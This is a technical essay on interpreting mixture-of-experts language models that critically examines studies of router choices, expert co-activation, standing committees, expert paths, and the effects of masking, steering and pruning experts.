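| | Original hidden states | Tuned hidden states |
|---|---|---|
| Original router | The original routes | The effect of the hidden states alone |
| Tuned router | The effect of the router alone | The tuned routes |

In the four-expert example, applying the original router to $h = (2, 1.2, 0)$ would show that the hidden state caused the swap. The comparison takes little compute because it needs only saved hidden states and a multiplication by each router matrix. It would also show whether the audio model's changed router weights or its shifted hidden states did more to redirect tokens.

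The next measurement is how much the expert's computation has changed. Researchers can give the old and new versions of expert $i$ the same hidden state and compute the relative change in output:

$$\delta_i(h) = \frac{\lVert E_i^{\text{new}}(h) - E_i^{\text{old}}(h)\rVert}{\lVert E_i^{\text{old}}(h)\rVert}$$

Because $h$ is held fixed, any difference comes from the expert's own weights. Xie and colleagues use a related quantity, the average squared change in output on earlier inputs, as a penalty to protect old abilities during training. Whether a label still fits depends on the direction of the change as well as its size. If an expert promotes the same words twice as strongly, $\delta_i$ is large but the label may still be accurate, while a smaller change could make the expert promote different words.

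The final step is to score the old labels on the tuned model, using the same passages and judge. To see how drift affects the score, suppose B runs on 100 of 800 tokens, and its label correctly flags 80 of these but also flags 140 of the other 700, for an F1 of 0.50. If fine-tuning replaces 10 of B's tokens with others at random, the label should correctly flag about 74, and F1 falls only to 0.46. If it replaces 60, the label should correctly flag about 44, and F1 falls to 0.28, barely above the 0.22 for always answering "active".

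An expert probably doesn't lose tokens at random. B is most likely to lose the tokens for which it was only narrowly selected. If B's label already missed many of those tokens, the label's score will fall less than in this example. Routing overlap alone doesn't measure this effect, so the labels need to be tested separately.

Researchers would also need to write new labels for the tuned experts with the same method. If an old label scores 0.30 and a new one scores 0.50, the expert has probably taken on a different role that people can still describe. If both score 0.30, relabeling hasn't helped, and the expert may have become harder to describe.

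## What can be credited to one expert when several act on each token?

An expert label describes one expert, but most MoE models run several experts on every token. The router in gpt-oss-20b selects 4 of 32 experts in each layer, which allows

$$\binom{32}{4} = 35{,}960$$

different expert sets. Any given expert belongs to $\binom{31}{3} = 4{,}495$ of them, so the statement "expert B ran" is compatible with 4,495 different combinations. The numbers grow quickly as developers divide layers into more experts.

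| Model | Experts per token | Possible expert sets | Sets that contain a given expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 2 of 8 | 28 | 7 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 4 of 32 | 35,960 | 4,495 |
| OLMoE | 8 of 64 | 4.4 billion | 553 million |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 8 of 128 | 1.4 trillion | 89 billion |

A model may never use most of these sets. But if B's effect depends on which other experts run, a label for B alone leaves out part of the explanation.

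### Dividing the credit

Inside one layer, the experts' outputs simply add up. The four-expert layer produces $0.75\,E_A(h) + 0.25\,E_B(h)$, so B's part is exactly $0.25\,E_B(h)$.

Dividing each expert's contribution by the layer's total doesn't always give a sensible share of the credit. Suppose expert A raises the score of the word "acid" by 3 and expert B lowers it by 2. The layer raises the score by 1, so A's share is 300% and B's is −200%. Ranking the experts by their direct contribution to a word, as Herbst and colleagues did, correctly puts A first, but A's contribution greatly overstates how far the layer as a whole favoured "acid". If A and B often run together and partly cancel, their combined effect is more informative than either contribution alone.

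Later layers don't simply add their inputs. For example, a neuron in the next layer might have activation $\max(0, x - 1)$, where experts A and B each add 0.6 to $x$. With both experts, $x$ is 1.2 and the activation is 0.2. With only one, $x$ is 0.6 and the activation is zero. Removing either expert therefore lowers the activation by 0.2, so the two separate effects sum to 0.4, twice the original activation.

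The opposite can happen too. A neuron with activation $\max(0, 0.5 - x)$ is silent when one or both experts run, but fires when neither does. Someone who removed one expert at a time would conclude that neither A nor B affected it.

The Shapley value, game theory's standard rule for such cases, averages the difference each participant makes over every order in which the participants could join. It gives A and B 0.1 each for the neuron that needs both. These shares add up to the joint effect, but they are a convention for splitting it and don't mean that A alone would have produced half.

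An expert's routing weight also depends on the other experts. *Advancing MoE Efficiency* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a router that, like Mixtral's, applies the softmax only to the selected scores. With such a router, B's score of 1.90 gives it a weight of 0.25 when it runs with A. If A were unavailable and B ran with C, the same score would give B a weight of about 0.51. B's contribution would roughly double without any change in the hidden state or in B. In a layer that applies the softmax to all experts' scores before selecting, B's weight would be 0.20 in both cases, though it would still depend on every other expert's score. A higher routing weight for B on one token than on another may therefore mean only that the other experts' scores were lower.

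### Different expert sets can give the same output

Jin and colleagues show that a model's output doesn't always reveal which experts produced it. They compare two expert sets that differ in one member, such as {A, B} and {A, C}, and list conditions under which the layer's output is identical:

- the experts in both sets have the same routing weights in each;
- the two swapped experts have equal routing weights;
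- the two swapped experts produce identical outputs on this input.

If the rest of the computation also stays the same, the next-token probabilities don't change. Jin and colleagues use this to argue that token probabilities can't reveal a change of route during reinforcement learning. The route still matters for training because it determines whether the update reaches B or C.

They present this as a possibility and don't measure how often it happens. Exact equality must be rare. When the layer normalises over the selected set, B and C can have equal weights only if their scores are tied, and two experts with different parameters will hardly ever produce the same vector. A near match is more plausible. If the weights are equal, the outputs of the two sets differ by

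$$y_{\{A,B\}} - y_{\{A,C\}} = g\,\big(E_B(h) - E_C(h)\big)$$

where $g$ is the weight that B and C share. The difference is small if the two experts do similar things or if $g$ is small. Experts near the cut-off, the ones most likely to swap places, also have the smallest weights in their sets. In the four-expert layer, B's weight is 0.250 and C's would be 0.246, so nearly all the difference would come from what the two experts compute.

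The conditions are also stricter than necessary. Two sets with no expert in common would give the same output if their weighted sums were equal, and even if the sums differ, the difference may have no effect in later layers. Yoon and colleagues found that the choice of experts at the last layer hardly mattered on most tokens, which suggests that different sets often lead to nearly the same final prediction, at least for text that the model predicts easily.

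When several experts act on each token, it is harder to infer from the route that any one of them caused the answer. Suppose the model gives an answer after running experts A and B, and would have given the same answer after running A and C. B still supplied part of the output that led to the answer. But the claim that the model would have answered differently without B is false if C replaces B, and may be true if nothing does. A record of the route shows which experts ran, but not which of these two comparisons someone means by "without B".

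### A standing committee?

If the router chose the same few experts for everything, the number of possible sets would matter less, and researchers could describe those few as a group. *The Illusion of Specialization* (January 2026) reports such a group, which it calls a standing committee, in OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B. The study sorts the 57 subjects of the MMLU exam into nine domains, such as physics, the humanities, and law and business. For each domain and layer, it averages the weight the router gives each expert. An expert is a candidate if it ranks among the top $k$ in at least eight of the nine domains. The committee consists of the candidates with the best trade-offs between a high average rank and a stable one.

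The committees have one to five members. According to the abstract, they consistently capture the majority of routing mass (the total weight the router assigns), but the study's full results are less uniform.

| Model | MoE layers | Committee's share of routing mass | Layers where it exceeds half |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE | 16 | 14.5 to 44.0% | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 26 | 20.4 to 70.5% | 10 |
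| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 48 | 14.2 to 67.0% | 5 |

The committee holds a majority in 15 of 90 layers. Its small size is also less surprising because the selection rule keeps it small. If a layer had eight candidates whose average ranks and stability were unrelated, the rule would keep 2.7 of them on average. Qwen3-30B-A3B's committees average 2.5 members and OLMoE's 1.7. Both models select eight experts per token, so they have about the same number of candidates even though one has 128 experts per layer and the other has 64. It is therefore less significant than the study suggests that committees stay small in the model with more experts.

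A larger problem is that, except where noted, the study measures routing only at the last token of each question. Prompts for multiple-choice exams usually end with the same few words whatever the subject. Because routing depends strongly on which token is being processed, the same experts would appear in every domain even if the router chose quite different experts for the questions themselves.

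The study's measure of concentration supports this suspicion. The Gini coefficient is 0 when all experts receive equal weight and close to 1 when one expert receives all of it. A layer that sent every question to the same 8 of 64 experts with equal weights would have a coefficient of 0.875. The average for OLMoE is 0.896, so the router must have used nearly the same 8 experts for almost every question. A router trained with a balancing penalty is unlikely to do this with ordinary tokens, but could easily do it with one recurring token.

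A second test used DeepSeek-V2-Lite with 1,000 samples of web text in ten languages, sorted into four language groups. Committees still appeared, although these samples don't share a fixed ending. In the 14 layers reported, the committees had one to four members and received 12 to 66% of the routing mass. Only 8 of their 28 members also belonged to the exam committee of the same layer, and no layer had more than one member in common. Chance would give about one match in total, so some experts do stay prominent on very different text. But most members changed with the text, so the committees are hardly "domain-invariant".

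The committee also depends on how many experts the router selects per token. When OLMoE was set to use 6 experts instead of 8, only 39% of the original committee members remained. With 4 experts, 17% remained, and with 12 or 16, less than 30% did.

The study suggests that committee members handle logic and grammar while other experts handle specialised knowledge, because tokens such as "Which", "Suppose", "the" and "in" often went to committee members in at least three domains. These words occur in every subject, so whichever experts receive them will look independent of subject. Calling the committee a "reasoning controller" requires evidence of what its members do with the tokens, beyond which tokens they receive.

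Suppressing the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite cut the share of correct MMLU answers from 39% to between 3 and 12%, and more than a third of the responses contained no answer. Among the responses that did contain one, between 5 and 19% were correct, below the 25% expected from guessing. This suggests that the edit damaged the way the model gives its answer, and the result is weak evidence about whether the model lost the ability to reason. The study acknowledges that it didn't suppress other experts for comparison.

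Even a genuine committee would do little to explain a particular behaviour. If expert B runs on nearly every token, the fact that it ran can't explain why the model answered two questions differently. B may be necessary for both answers, but the difference must come from something that varied, such as the other experts or the hidden state.

### How often experts run together

OLMoE's developers measured how often pairs of experts run together on ordinary web text. For experts $i$ and $j$ in the same layer, they define co-activation as

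$$\text{co-activation}(i, j) = \frac{N_{ij}}{N_i}$$

where $N_{ij}$ counts the tokens on which both run and $N_i$ counts the tokens on which $i$ runs. If the other seven experts in each set were a random draw, the value would be 7/63, or about 11%.

OLMoE's developers found no strong co-activation among its experts, apart from a few groups of two or three. This counts against a standing committee in OLMoE on ordinary text, because experts that ran on most tokens would also run together on most tokens. The developers interpret the result as a sign that the experts have little redundancy, but that doesn't quite follow, since two experts could do the same job on different tokens without ever running together.

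One of the exceptions is a pair of experts in the model's seventh layer, 23 and 48, which run together about 60% of the time, more than five times the chance rate. Both receive connecting words such as "So", "Then" and "Therefore", so a label like "handles connectives" fits both. If the model continues an argument correctly after "Therefore", the routing record provides no basis for crediting one over the other. A researcher could compare the tokens on which only one of them runs, but those tokens probably differ in other ways too, because something led the router to separate the two experts there.

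Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern in LLaMA-MoE, which selects 2 of 8 experts, and Qwen1.5-MoE, which selects 4 of 60 and adds shared experts. Most experts ran with a wide range of others, but each ran more often with some than with the rest. They then let the router pick the top-ranked expert for each token freely, but limited its other choices to that expert's most frequent partners. As a control, they used random lists of partners instead. They fine-tuned both models under each rule and tested them on ten benchmarks. The average accuracies, in percent, were as follows.

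| Model | Any partners | Frequent partners | Random partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-MoE | 56.6 | 57.1 | 56.0 |
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 61.5 | 61.8 | 60.3 |

Restricting the router to frequent partners did not lower benchmark scores, and restricting it to random partners lowered them by only about one point. Many of the possible combinations thus seem dispensable, as one would expect if different expert sets often do nearly the same work. This evidence is limited because fine-tuning gave the experts a chance to adapt to their new partners. Also, LLaMA-MoE scores about 25% on three of the ten benchmarks, no better than guessing on four-choice questions, so a loss there would hardly show.

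### Patterns across layers

Experts in different layers can also run together regularly. Tang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Hidden Collaboration within Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models*, looked for such patterns with dictionary learning, the family of methods to which SAEs belong. They ran a model called phi-moe on 2,812 questions from five subjects in MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. For each question, they added up each expert's routing weights over all tokens. This gives a matrix $X$ with a row for every expert in the model and a column for every question, which they approximate as

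$$X \approx D\,R$$

Each column of $D$ is a pattern, a group of experts from any layers that tend to be active together. The matrix $R$ records how strongly each pattern is active for each question. A further step splits broad patterns into finer ones.

Expert 21 in layer 5 and expert 3 in layer 6, for example, often run together. In a direct count of all pairs and triplets of experts, 60% of the learned patterns matched combinations in the most frequent tenth. Colouring the words of a question by pattern showed that some patterns covered recognisable groups, such as mathematical calculation or key verbs. Questions in mathematics, physics and computer science used similar experts, while law questions used different ones.

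Tang and colleagues call these patterns collaboration, but their data can't show that the experts worked on the same tokens. Suppose one expert handles digits and another handles the word "which". Both will be active in most mathematics questions, so they may form a pattern without ever processing the same token. Even experts that run on the same token may process it independently. Collaboration in a stronger sense would mean that the later expert uses the earlier one's output. A researcher could test for this by removing the output of expert 21 in layer 5 and checking whether expert 3 in layer 6 then computes something different on the same tokens.

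### Is one expert enough?

In *MoE Lens: An Expert Is All You Need*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) argue that combinations of experts matter much less than all this suggests. They studied DeepSeekMoE, which selects 6 of 64 experts per layer and has two shared experts that process every token. If they are right, researchers could credit the top-ranked expert with nearly everything its layer does.

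They compared two hidden states at each layer. Both start from $u$, the hidden state after the attention block. One adds only the top-ranked expert's output, and the other adds the outputs of all six:

$$H_1 = u + g_1 E_1(h), \qquad H_6 = u + \sum_{i=1}^{6} g_i E_i(h)$$

The cosine similarity between the two reached 0.95 in some layers. Chaudhari and colleagues also used the model's output matrix to convert both into word predictions, which were nearly the same. They conclude that the other five experts contribute very little.

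But $u$ is part of both vectors, and it can be much larger than anything the experts add. Suppose $u = (10, 0, 0)$, the top expert adds (0, 1, 0) and all six together add (0, 1, 3). Then $H_1$ is (10, 1, 0) and $H_6$ is (10, 1, 3). The cosine between them is 0.96, but the cosine between the two expert contributions is only 0.32. The other five experts supplied most of the update, yet the comparison makes them look unimportant. Leaving $u$ out of both vectors would give a fairer measure. The similarity between the predictions is weak evidence for the same reason, because a prediction based on $u$ alone might already be close.

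The change in perplexity is better evidence because it comes from running the model with fewer experts. Chaudhari and colleagues report that perplexity rose only 5% when the model used one routed expert instead of six. However, their plot shows the logarithm of perplexity, and a 5% rise in the logarithm would mean a larger rise in perplexity itself, for example from 10 to about 11.2.

Two other runs would help in interpreting the result, one with no routed experts and one with a single lower-ranked expert. The shared experts process every token, and if they and the attention layers can predict most ordinary text, the model may lose little even without the top expert. If a lower-ranked expert did nearly as well as the top one, there would be no reason to credit the top expert in particular. A small average loss can also hide large losses on a few tokens, which matters because an explanation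 of a specific behaviour is usually about a few tokens.

The result makes it plausible that DeepSeekMoE can do without many of its selected experts on typical text, but it doesn't show that the top expert's label describes what the layer does when all six run.

### Following one token through many layers

Ye and colleagues, by contrast, propose a larger unit, the expert path, which is the list of top-ranked experts that a token is routed to in consecutive layers. They accept that individual experts respond to unrelated things but argue that paths do not. They recorded paths through layers 8 to 16 of gpt-oss-20b for about ten million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish text, then looked at tokens with identical paths.

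Many of these groups had a clear theme. One contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning. Another contained "cholesterol", "sugar", the Spanish word for fat and the Chinese word for blood lipids. Other groups were for exhibitions and for brand names such as Adidas and McDonald. Ye and colleagues say these examples are typical of thousands of others.

Ye and colleagues also traced 500 paths of the colon through all 48 layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B. The colons introduced a type in program code (as in "a: int"), introduced a list, or separated hours from minutes. In a diagram of the paths, each use follows a visibly different bundle of experts. Ye and colleagues had prompted language models to write the examples of each use.

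The colon example shows that the router's choices depend on context, as Hayashi and colleagues found by a different method. It is weaker evidence that a path has a single meaning. The colons appear in contexts that differ in almost every respect, including the surrounding words and whether the text is code, so the paths may differ for many reasons unrelated to the colon's function. A harder test would use colons that have the same function in very different texts, or different functions in very similar texts.

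### How good is the evidence that paths have one meaning?

The main numerical evidence comes from groups of tokens rather than paths, because Ye and colleagues wanted to compare the router-visible and router-blind parts of the hidden state, and only the visible part determines a path. At each layer, they sorted the tokens into 32 clusters by the similarity of their visible parts, and did the same with the blind parts and with whole hidden states. Tokens that shared a cluster at all nine layers formed a group. The researchers sampled 100 groups of each kind, had an automatic rater discard those without a clear theme, and looked at ten tokens from each of the rest.

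| Vectors used to form the groups | Groups with a clear theme | Distinct tokens among ten |
|---|---|---|
| Router-visible part | at least 95% | 4.3 |
| Whole hidden state | at least 95% | 1.4 |
| Router-blind part | at least 95% | 1.1 |

Groups of ten that average 1.1 distinct tokens are nearly always one word repeated ten times, so their themes are trivial. Groups based on the visible part contain about four different words and still have a clear theme, which is good evidence that the visible part contains information about something more general than the token.

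It doesn't show that paths are more interpretable than the alternatives, because almost every group passed in all three cases. Ye and colleagues also didn't have the rater judge groups of tokens that share only one expert, a comparison their claim about experts and paths requires. The visible part is also much smaller than the hidden state, and may merge different words merely because it leaves out detail. A random summary of the hidden state with equally few dimensions would be a useful control.

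Any method of grouping tokens gives purer groups when tokens must meet more conditions. Tokens that share expert 5 in layer 8 may be mixed, and those that also share expert 12 in layer 9 will be less mixed. With enough layers, each token would have its own path, and every group would be perfectly coherent because it had only one member. The purity of the groups therefore means little unless we also know how many tokens they contain.

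With 32 experts and nine layers, the number of possible paths is

$$32^9 \approx 35 \text{ trillion}$$

which is about 3.5 million for every token in the sample. If tokens took paths at random, only one or two pairs among all ten million tokens would be expected to match. Thousands of groups with shared paths are thus far more than chance would produce, and the routers must favour a tiny fraction of the possible paths.

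But Ye and colleagues don't report what fraction of tokens share a path with other tokens. Even 10,000 groups of 50 tokens would cover only 5% of the sample, leaving the claim that each path has one meaning untested for the other 95%. Some matches may also be uninteresting, since web text contains many repeated passages and identical text produces identical paths. A better measure would be the fraction of tokens whose path also occurs in a passage with different text.

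A meaning can also be spread over many paths. Suppose two uses of "overseas" have an 80% chance of sharing the top expert in each of nine layers, independently of the other layers. They would share the whole path only 13% of the time, since $0.8^9 \approx 0.13$. A person who knew what one path meant would miss most uses of the word. In Ye and colleagues' sense, a path can have a single meaning even if most tokens with that meaning take other paths.

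Following only the top expert makes matches more likely but leaves out most of the computation. Since gpt-oss-20b selects four experts per layer, a token passes through 36 experts in nine layers, and the path includes only nine of them. Two tokens on the same path could differ in all the other 27. Recording all four experts at each layer would cover every expert that ran, but there would be about $10^{41}$ possible paths, and two tokens from different passages would be unlikely to match.

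### Explaining a behaviour or recording it in more detail

A token's path gives more information about it than a single expert does. If two colons are routed to the same top experts up to layer 5 and different ones afterwards, a researcher knows that context had changed the top choice by layer 6 and can examine how the two hidden states differ there.

Still, naming the path raises the same questions about the router's choice and the expert's output as naming one expert does, but raises them nine times. The tokens for "cholesterol" and "sugar" can take the same path while the experts produce different outputs for each, which is presumably necessary for the model to treat the two words differently.

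It is also unclear whether the path produces the shared meaning or only reflects it. Earlier layers may already have given "overseas" and its Chinese equivalents similar hidden states by layer 8, in which case the routers would score them similarly and their paths would match. In Ye and colleagues' comparison, groups formed from the router-blind part were as likely to have a clear theme as those formed from the visible part, although the blind part does not affect the choice of experts at its layer. A recognisable theme is therefore not evidence that the grouping controls anything.

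Changing the path would be a more direct test. A researcher could force the colon in "09:30" through the experts that usually process a colon in program code, and see whether the model predicts the name of a data type instead of minutes. If it did, the path would help explain how the model treats the colon. If the model still predicted minutes, the hidden state would be carrying that information whichever experts ran. Ye and colleagues suggest altering the visible part to steer the choice of experts, but leave open how this would affect the model's behaviour.

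## Does switching experts on or off show what they explain?

A routing record can show that an expert ran when a model did something, but not that the expert affected what the model did. To test that, researchers change what the expert does and run the same input again. They can switch an expert off by changing one number in the router's output, but interpreting the result is harder, mainly because the router then selects another expert in its place.

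### What each edit does to a layer

In the four-expert layer, A scores 3.00, B 1.90, C 1.88 and D −2.00, and the router selects A and B. The common edits to B have these effects:

| Edit | Experts that run | Layer output |
|---|---|---|
| None | A and B | $0.75\,E_A + 0.25\,E_B$ |
| Zero B's output after selection | A and B | $0.75\,E_A$ |
| Mask B before selection | A and C | $0.75\,E_A + 0.25\,E_C$ |
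| Force B by raising its score to the highest | A and B | $0.50\,E_A + 0.50\,E_B$ |
| Multiply B's score by 1.2 | A and B | $0.67\,E_A + 0.33\,E_B$ |
| Multiply B's score by 0.8 | A and C | $0.75\,E_A + 0.25\,E_C$ |

Masking gives B a very low score, which brings in C, so the experiment compares B with C and not B with nothing. Lasby, Lazarevich and colleagues (2025), in *REAP the Experts*, analyse the same exchange for pruning, which removes experts permanently to save memory. They call the difference between the lost output and its replacement the substitution error, and show that it can be as large as

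$$g_B\big(\lVert E_B(h)\rVert + \lVert E_C(h)\rVert\big)$$

where $g_B$ is B's routing weight. Zeroing B changes the layer's output by only $g_B\lVert E_B(h)\rVert$. If B's output was close to zero and C's is large and unsuitable, masking B therefore does damage that has little to do with B.

Rescaling can also have unexpected effects. Multiplying B's score by 0.8 gives 1.52, which is below C's score, so this mild reduction has the same effect as masking B. Multiplying D's score by 1.2 lowers it from −2.00 to −2.40, because the score is negative. Forcing D to run by giving it the top score would remove B and also cut A's weight from 0.75 to 0.50, so any change in behaviour could come from adding D, removing B or reducing A's weight.

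### Masking the experts for one language

The most informative masking experiment on an ordinary model concerns languages. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, recorded which experts Qwen3-30B-A3B selected for the same reading passages in ten languages. They took the 15 experts that each language used most in each layer, and called an expert exclusive to a language if that language accounted for more than 40% of its use, after adjusting for the amount of text. They then masked one language's exclusive experts in five early, five middle or five late layers and tested the model on mathematics problems in eight languages.

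The table shows accuracy in percent, along with a score for how consistently the model answered in the language of the question.

| Language masked and tested | Accuracy, no mask | Accuracy, early mask | Accuracy, late mask | Consistency, no mask | Consistency, late mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8 | 6.8 | 20.4 | 90.8 | 85.6 |
| Bengali | 84.8 | 53.6 | 72.4 | 97.6 | 24.8 |
| German | 88.8 | 85.6 | 90.4 | 86.0 | 12.4 |
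| French | 86.4 | 87.2 | 88.0 | 88.0 | 3.6 |
| Spanish | 92.8 | 92.4 | 91.2 | 95.6 | 90.4 |

With the late French experts masked, the model solved French problems as well as before but almost never stayed in French. Masking the early Swahili experts made the answers much worse but didn't change their language. Masking experts in the middle layers had little effect, apart from a loss of 6.8 points in Swahili. The late experts also mattered when the model only had to repeat a text in the same language, so the effect does not depend on mathematics.

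As a control, Chen, Cai and colleagues tested the other languages under each mask, and their average accuracy never fell by more than 2.7 points. This control is weaker than it looks, because masking an expert that rarely runs on German text can hardly affect German. The rule for choosing exclusive experts therefore guarantees in advance that the other languages will be largely unaffected. A stricter test would mask an equal number of other experts that run just as often on the target language. But the rule does not imply that early masks should damage understanding and late masks the choice of language, so this contrast is evidence about what the experts do.

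Masking the early Bengali experts also lowered Swahili accuracy from 54.8 to 34.4%, a large side effect that the averages hide. This drop accounts for the whole 2.7-point average loss, since the other six languages gained slightly on balance. Masking the early Swahili experts lowered Bengali accuracy by 12 points. The two languages are unrelated and use different scripts, but both are scarce in training data compared with the other six. Some of these experts may handle text that the model knows poorly, whatever the language. If so, the label "Bengali expert" would correctly describe when the router mostly selects them but not what they do.

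### Making selected experts run more

In *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025) had more success switching experts on than off. They found experts that a model selects much more often on English mathematics than on general English text, and raised these experts' router scores while the model solved problems in other languages. A soft intervention adds half a standard deviation of the layer's scores to the expert's score. A hard intervention sets the expert's score to the highest in the layer, which makes the router select it for every token.

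Promoting 22 experts in the middle layers of Qwen3-30B-A3B raised its average accuracy in ten languages other than English from 76.4 to 78.0%. Promoting 12 experts in Phi-3.5-MoE raised it from 57.5 to 58.9%, and promoting 9 in gpt-oss-20b raised it from 68.9 to 71.5%. A similar intervention for medical questions added 0.7 to 1.0 points. The gains are small and uneven. In gpt-oss-20b, accuracy rose 9.6 points in Swahili but fell 2.8 in Chinese. Bandarkar and colleagues tuned the selection threshold and the strength of the intervention for each model, which can inflate small gains if the tuning and the test share questions.

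The failed variants make the result more convincing. Promoting experts just outside the chosen layers made the models worse, as did promoting experts for multilingual text, and switching experts off never helped. English accuracy in mathematics fell slightly in all three models, which fits the idea that the experts were underused only in other languages. In gpt-oss-20b, however, the hard intervention helped even though it forced experts onto every token, while the router might have chosen them for as few as 35% of tokens in English mathematics. The experiment shows that these experts can be useful for mathematics, but the label "mathematics expert" doesn't explain which tokens they should be used for.

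Bandarkar and colleagues also report that no expert was specialised both for a task and for languages other than English, and they take this as striking evidence that the model separates language from reasoning. But so few experts were above the threshold that little overlap would be expected by chance. Qwen3's 28 target layers contain 3,584 experts. If 100 of them were multilingual, 22 experts chosen at random would include 0.6 of them on average.

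Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Activated*, changed the weights of two kinds of expert in Mixtral, DeepSeek-MoE and Qwen-MoE. Their domain experts are those that the router selects often and confidently on one kind of text. Their driver experts are those for which a small disturbance of the router's scores changes the model's output most. They multiplied the scores of one group by a factor such as 1.2 or 0.8. On a test of recognising emotions in television dialogue, accuracy changed as follows:

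| Model | Unchanged | Domain experts up | Domain experts down | Driver experts up | Driver experts down |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 51.4 | 54.6 | 44.1 | 56.9 | 43.1 |
| DeepSeek-MoE | 60.8 | 62.4 | 55.3 | 64.4 | 51.5 |
| Qwen-MoE | 61.3 | 62.5 | 54.2 | 64.3 | 50.3 |

Some of this follows from the definitions, since an expert chosen because disturbing it changes the output will change the output when disturbed again. The definitions don't determine the direction of the change, which was consistent. But Hu and colleagues report no tests of randomly chosen experts or of one domain's experts on another domain, so the losses could reflect the harm from disturbing any heavily used expert. In the mathematics results, each model's scores after raising domain experts and after raising driver experts are identical to four decimal places, although lowering the two groups gives different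 scores. One row may therefore be a copying error.

### Busy experts that hardly matter

In *Ban&Pick* (September 2025), Chen, Wang and colleagues listed the experts that Qwen3-30B-A3B selected on mathematics questions at more than six times the average rate. They removed each expert in turn on 1,000 questions and used the Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the model's next-token probabilities changed. Most removals made a negligible difference. Three had noticeably larger effects, and the largest came from removing expert 18 in layer 9, with a divergence of about 0.16.

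An expert can thus be used heavily for mathematics without being needed for it, at least when the router can select a substitute. Setting each expert's output to zero instead would show how many of the negligible effects remain.

Chen, Wang and colleagues then took 24 competition problems that the model had failed and forced each expert to run. With expert 18, the model solved five of them. Most other candidates produced little or no improvement, so the five are less likely to have been lucky second attempts. But forcing the important experts to replace others on every token was unreliable, and it lowered accuracy on two of three mathematics tests. Bringing them in only when they already ranked among the router's top 16 worked best.

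They used the same method to find important experts for general reasoning and for code, and tested each group of two or three experts on all three kinds of task.

| Experts brought in | AIME 2024 (mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | HumanEval+ (code) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.7 | 65.7 | 71.3 |
| Mathematics | 85.3 | 65.2 | 72.0 |
| General reasoning | 82.0 | 69.2 | 72.6 |
| Code | 81.3 | 65.7 | 75.6 |

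Each group helped most on its own kind of task. That pattern is better evidence of specialisation than any single gain, and the researchers chose the experts using different questions from those in the table. But the largest gain in each column is only seven more correct answers, out of 150 attempts on AIME, 198 on GPQA and 164 on HumanEval+.

### Removing half of the experts

Pruning is a more drastic intervention. Lasby and colleagues multiply an expert's routing weight by the length of its output vector, average this product over the tokens the expert receives, and remove the experts with the lowest averages. Herbst and colleagues used the maximum of the same product to find an expert's strongest snippets. When Lasby and colleagues removed half of the experts from two very large models, Qwen3-Coder-480B and Kimi-K2, the models became at most 2% worse at writing code.

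The method needs sample text, and the choice of text affects what the pruned model can still do. *OMP-MoE* (2026) compares pruning methods on Qwen3-30B-A3B with half of the experts removed. The model pruned with the paper's own method scored 0.898 on school mathematics problems when the sample text was mathematical, against 0.891 for the full model. When the sample was code, it scored 0.896 on a coding test, against 0.933 for the full model. Pruning with the method of Lasby and colleagues gave scores of 0.895 and 0.878 on the same tests.

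*Benchmarking Composable Compression Techniques in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (2026) reports results that don't fit the idea that pruning finds the mathematics experts and the code experts. After 30% of the experts in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B were removed, the version pruned with mathematical text did best on HumanEval, a coding test. Pruning with general web text gave 0.281 on HumanEval and 0.524 on MBPP, another test of short Python programs, while pruning with the standard mixture of texts gave 0.713 and 0.148. If pruning had kept or removed a set of "code experts", the two scores should have risen and fallen together. The experts that made the difference may handle something narrower, such as the answer format each test expects.

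Success after pruning also doesn't show that the remaining experts are specialists. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) examines Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, which has 512 experts per layer. It compares the 384 experts per layer that are kept when the model is pruned for code with the 384 that the model uses most on ARC visual puzzles. The two lists share 287 experts per layer, about the 288 expected by chance, yet the model pruned for code scored 52% on a fresh set of puzzles. The paper warns that the lists were made using different ranking methods as well as different kinds of text, so the overlap doesn't establish that the two skills are independent. The puzzle score does show that a model can keep much of an ability even when the experts to remove were chosen without considering that ability.

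Pruning experiments therefore support the claim that the remaining experts, as a group, are enough for a particular test. That claim depends on the test used. Wang and colleagues found that in gpt-oss-20b, experts that seem dispensable while the model processes a prompt can matter when it generates an answer.

Lasby and colleagues also found that, on tasks where the model has to write text, averaging two experts into one did more harm than deleting one of them, even though the merged expert keeps something of both. They attribute this to the loss of the router's control. If the router gives expert B most of the weight on one token and expert C most of it on the next, no fixed blend of the two can match both. An expert's contribution therefore depends partly on when the router uses it, which a label for the expert's weights alone would leave out.

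### A selection space built to be readable

If ordinary routers are hard to read, one could build a router whose choices are easier to inspect. Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, trained models of 76 to 84 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, with eight layers of 1,024 experts. Each expert reads one direction $d_i$ of the hidden state and writes along one direction $u_i$:

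$$E_i(h) = u_i\,\mathrm{SiLU}(d_i \cdot h)$$

The router uses a learned matrix $P$ to project the hidden state down to 64 numbers. Each expert has a learned point $c_i$ in this 64-dimensional space, and the router picks the experts whose points have the highest cosine similarity to the projected hidden state.

Ternovtsii and Bilak name an expert by listing the words that its output direction makes more likely. One expert promotes "before", "after", "prior" and "earlier", and another promotes European capitals. A single direction need not stand for a single concept, although they call the experts monosemantic by construction. They inspected the experts and found that about 15% have ten top words that all fit one category, and 65% are moderately polysemantic.

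Their causal tests use several kinds of edit:

- Moving the token's position towards the point of a time expert raised the probability of time words on 43 of 44 prompts, with a median increase of 321%.
- Blocking one time expert lowered that probability by 34%, and blocking one geography expert lowered the probability of place words by 23%. Blocking an expert for numbers or for connecting words had almost no effect.
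- Rewriting the geography expert's output direction lowered the probability of place words by 46% and left unrelated prompts unchanged.

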